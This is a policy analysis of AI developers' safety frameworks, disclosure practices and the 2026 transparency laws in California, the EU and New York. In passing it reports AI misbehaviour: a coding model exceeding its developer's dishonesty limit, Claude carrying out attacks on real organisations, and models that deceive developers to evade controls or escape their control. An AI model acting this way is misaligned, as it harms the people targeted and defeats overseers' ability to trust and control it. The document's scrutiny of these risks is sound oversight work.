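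IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, had the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues. Business customers often want documentation before they buy, so competing for them can give companies a reason to disclose more. But none of the three is competing to build the most capable model, and they probably have fewer secrets that OpenAI or Google would want. Their scores show that a company can sell AI while being open, but not that a leading developer could be equally open without falling behind its competitors.

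### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic openly blamed competition when it loosened its framework in February 2026. It described a "collective action problem" in which the overall danger depends on every developer and no single company can control it. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For this reason, it said of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

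Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast about its competitors. Competition wasn't its only reason, since Holden Karnofsky also thought the old thresholds had distorted the company's assessment of risk.

The old promises were always conditional. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from a lower standard and promised to raise it in circumstances listed in an appendix, rather than starting from a high standard that it could lower if others fell short.

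| Circumstances | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
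| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises depend heavily on what other companies disclose. Anthropic can't have strong evidence that all its competitors are well protected if even one of them publishes little about its safeguards. In that case the second promise would never take effect, however good the competitors' protections were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which circumstances apply and will have to use its judgement.

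OpenAI had added a different kind of condition in April 2025. Kahn and Nolan reported that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. One careless competitor may be enough to lower the standard under OpenAI's rule, whereas Anthropic's second promise raises the standard only if every relevant competitor is careful. Both rules give a company a reason to look closely at its competitors' safety evidence.

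These clauses weaken what companies promise to do, but they don't necessarily reduce what companies publish. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires more disclosure when competition affects a decision. If the company believes that the industry's models pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must explain in a published risk report how its models and protections compare with theirs. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

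Williams and Freund welcomed the promise to match better protections because it could lead companies to compete on safety, but they worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to loosen their own rules. Later revisions show no clear pattern. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in April 2026, while xAI did the opposite in June.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that openness can help competitors restrain each other. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper in which researchers from MIT and Columbia used game theory to study whether competing AI companies could slow down together. The paper identifies two requirements, trust and transparency. A company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether the others are doing the same. But the details most useful for checking on a competitor may also be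 the most useful for catching up with it.

### Will model reports get worse?

One critic predicted in 2026 that model reports would get worse by default, mostly because companies would have more incentive to mislead. As models become more dangerous, a company will have to distort the truth more if it wants to call the risk low. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, so an honest report could do the company more harm. Near the end of a race, companies will see more clearly what they could lose by slowing down, and they might then want to keep information from the public, governments and even their own employees.

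The critic also expected more practical problems. Companies would have more research secrets and guard them more closely, so their reports would rely more on evidence readers can't see. They might test early versions of a model instead of the one they release. They might also have AI systems write the reports before those systems are good enough. The critic thought this last problem could be temporary, because people won't rely on AI that is obviously bad at the job, and AI that is very good at it would do no harm.

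The reports could improve. AI systems can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, companies may try harder as the reports become more important, and governments and competitors will have more reason to read them closely. The critic expected these improvements to be too small to offset the stronger incentives to mislead.

The record so far supports only part of this forecast. Anthropic's redactions fit the prediction about secrets, and its public description of its research speed-up in August had the kind of favourable wording the critic feared. But Meta's reports got better as its models became more dangerous, and Anthropic published embarrassing failures of its own safeguards in August. The forecast mainly concerns cases where an honest report might lead a government to stop a company, and few reports have yet been published in such cases.

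The critic wanted outsiders to examine these reports much more closely, but warned them not to be harsher on a company that publishes a poor report than on one that publishes nothing. Otherwise, companies would be safest publishing nothing. The critic suggested that outsiders who criticise a report also name the competitors that haven't disclosed whether they have the same problem.

Others think outsiders have been too lenient with the leading companies, given the stakes and the pace of progress. The two views are compatible, because a reviewer can criticise a bad argument harshly and still penalise a missing one more. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already do roughly this. They criticised the three leading companies but graded them well above those that disclosed little or nothing.

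News coverage can put developers that disclose problems at a disadvantage. When Anthropic revealed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for its contractors, the headlines were about Anthropic. A competitor that had the same gap but didn't report it would have had no headlines.

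## Have disclosure laws raised the standard?

Laws have turned some of the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 into legal duties, but they have not clearly improved the evidence that the public sees. California requires large developers to publish safety documents and follow them, but sets no standard for the tests behind them. The EU's code of practice does set one, but the detailed evidence goes to a regulator. New York's law, which is similar to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

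### Who has to publish what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage.

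The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The Act presumes that these duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting still assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

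New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same size thresholds as California's law.

| | California | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
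| Public safety framework | Yes, with a yearly review | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | Yes, "in detail", with a yearly review |
| Public report on a new model | By release, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | A summary, on the same condition | As in California |
| For the regulator only | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The full framework and model report | As in California |
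| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties differ greatly. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in spring 2026. At that rate the company earned $1 million in under half an hour, while a 3% fine would be about $600 million. Lawmakers in both states had originally proposed higher maximums. California's was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly, and New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents,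 test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California's deadline for model reports would have settled part of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer must publish its report by the time it makes a model available to others, even if it calls the release a preview. Google might still have argued that an "experimental" release was mainly for evaluating the model, a purpose the law exempts. The deadline applied when Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, 20 days before the date on the model's full safety report. The law requires only summaries at release, and Meta may have published enough on launch day, so the gap doesn't show a breach.

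California's duty to report incidents is narrow. It mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Claude's attacks on real organisations in 2026 probably fell outside this duty, since nobody is known to have been hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The EU code is much more likely to cover such attacks, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

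### Documents, explanations and evidence

Some of these duties require only that a developer publish a document covering certain subjects. Others require the developer to give reasons, and a few require evidence that meets a quality standard.

| Duty | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A document covering ten subjects | An explanation, with measurable levels of risk and reasons for choosing them |
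| Change to the framework | An explanation within 30 days | An explanation of how and why it changed |
| Report on a model | A document with summaries | An explanation, supported by evidence of a set quality |
| Incident report | A short description | An explanation, including the root cause |

Of the three, only the EU code covers the quality of tests in much detail. Signatories must make their tests valid and reproducible, and must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it. They must also test their safeguards against attack and leave a safety margin for errors such as failing to draw out an ability.

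The code also fills the three most important gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the spring 2025 reports. A developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test, describe how it elicited the model's abilities, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

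But the public may see none of this, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. It can also remove sensitive commercial information. The code's effect also depends heavily on how strictly the AI Office interprets words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". A requirement for valid tests will have little effect unless the office has staff with time to check them. The code's chairs thought that the office's AI safety unit needed 100 staff, and warned in 2025 that its existing staff were excellent but few.

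California's law leaves much more room for a weak argument. Suppose that in the invented virology test, the model instead scores 65%, above the undergraduates' 60%. In its framework, the developer says only that it will consider test results and expert judgement when deciding whether a model could seriously help a novice. At release, it publishes a summary that gives the score and states that no outsiders took part and that its experts judged the model to be below the threshold.

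That disclosure would probably satisfy the law. The developer would not have to say that undergraduates average 60%, that its testers had counted refusals as wrong answers, or what score would have changed its conclusion. Under New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail", the developer might have to explain its decision rule more fully, but the rule could still be a bad one.

### What the rules against false statements add

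In both states, a developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. These rules are broader than the publication duties because they apply to any statement, including one in a voluntary risk report or a blog post. They don't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

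In the virology example, the developer would be in legal trouble if it claimed that the model scored below undergraduates. Leaving out the undergraduates' score is harder to judge. A prosecutor could call the summary misleading, but the developer could reply that it sincerely trusted its experts.

Anthropic's reports show how much the exception matters. In February 2026 the company rated its biological risk "very low" while its filters were off for thousands of contractors. It didn't know they were off, so it could plausibly claim good faith, though someone might ask whether it was reasonable not to have checked. Its August statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" is a closer case, because Anthropic knew its estimate was just under two. But the statement matched that estimate, so a prosecutor would have to show that accurate wording was materially misleading.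 The rules probably discourage outright lies about test results, but they do little about poor reasoning or favourable wording.

### How companies have responded

Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework*, separate from its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the California law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

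Gallagher argues that separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework lets Anthropic keep its detailed promises voluntary while making only vague ones legally binding. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding protections attached to them. The criticism is serious because California penalises a developer that breaks its own framework but largely lets the developer decide what the framework promises. However, the rule on false statements still applies to what Anthropic says about the voluntary policy.

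The compliance framework goes beyond the law in one respect. Zhu found that Anthropic promises a changelog as well as the required justification for each material update. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts the framework, so readers can't compare the texts to check the changes Anthropic describes.

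When Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it also moved its commitments on security audits from the policy to a compliance document. Its account of the revision does not connect the two documents. Zhu treats such moves as loosening the original policy. But if Anthropic uses the new document to comply with California's law, the move may have made those commitments easier to enforce.

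The EU code seems to have influenced xAI's June 2026 framework. The framework's "risk acceptance criteria" and new category for harmful manipulation closely match terms in the code. But the code also requires measurable levels for each of its four main risks, while xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with an overall judgement.

California's law gives companies a reason to replace specific limits with overall judgement. If it had been in force in August 2025, xAI might have faced a penalty for releasing a coding model that exceeded the company's own dishonesty limit. The same release would have been very hard to challenge under a framework that relied on overall judgement. The maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely to be xAI's main reason for changing the rule, but the law doesn't reward companies for making promises that outsiders can check.

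### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own frameworks. xAI's release came before California's law took effect, but the OpenAI and Google cases date from February 2026, when breaking a framework could also break the law.

OpenAI and two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous and did not require them for this model, while the critics thought the wording was clear. If the critics are right, OpenAI could be liable even if it acted in good faith, because the good-faith exception covers what a developer says, not whether it follows its framework. OpenAI's admission that its measures might seem to fall short would help it more against a charge of misleading the public, but the admission came on page 29 of the safety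 report, after OpenAI had written in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards".

In February, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode and said it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a model it had already tested. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been using this new model since the update. If so, people had access to a new model for seven days without a report on it. Even if Deep Think ran on the old model, California requires a new report if the update made it a "substantially modified" version. But each developer defines what counts as substantial in its own framework, so Google has some control over the rule others would use to judge it.

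Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, mentions no official investigation or penalty in any of these cases. She notes that no independent body could settle the OpenAI dispute before the model's release. A nonprofit's accusation has no legal effect by itself, since only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

xAI's June 2026 revision raises a simpler question. California requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Zhu found 44 material changes in the revision, including additions, and no published account of any of them. Zhu doesn't call this a breach or examine whether the law covers xAI, but if it does, xAI would need to show that it had published a justification somewhere.

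### Should developers have to list every change?

The law has not obviously made developers more open about changes to their frameworks. Zhu compared three revisions made before 1 January 2026 with five made after it, leaving out xAI because it published no accounts. Developers left 60% of material changes unannounced or only partly announced before that date, and 67% after it. The share they didn't mention at all rose from 23% to 35%.

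These figures can't show that the law failed. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic fully announced a smaller share of its changes than before, and Google DeepMind a larger one. California also requires only a justification for a revision, so a developer can comply by giving general reasons without saying which commitments it changed.

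Zhu proposes that developers be required to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Otherwise, an auditor who sees only the latest framework will accept every earlier weakening as the normal standard. Anthropic's small April 2026 revision shows that the idea is practical. Its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries did not fully cover two of them.

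Developers might still comply in form alone. A marked-up copy can hide one important change among hundreds of wording corrections, and even Anthropic's copy didn't make clear whether two of the five changes were stricter or looser. Developers would also decide for themselves which changes were material. Requiring both a marked-up copy and a list would reduce the problem, because readers could check each against the other for omissions. A missing item would also be easier to prove than a misleading tone in a long announcement.

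A complete list would help people notice when a promise became weaker, but it wouldn't improve the promise or the evidence. To improve them, Gallagher wants independent experts to write minimum standards under government oversight, as accountants do for company accounts in the US. She also cites the opposing view of Dean Ball, who argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that California was wise to leave the details open. His argument is stronger against fixing particular tests in law than against requiring developers to report basic facts, such as a human baseline or how they elicited a model's abilities.

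New York could add requirements of this kind without passing another law. The new office that will administer the RAISE Act, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can consider further reporting and publication rules. The office could lose that power if Congress follows the White House's March 2026 recommendation to override state AI laws. The White House did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.
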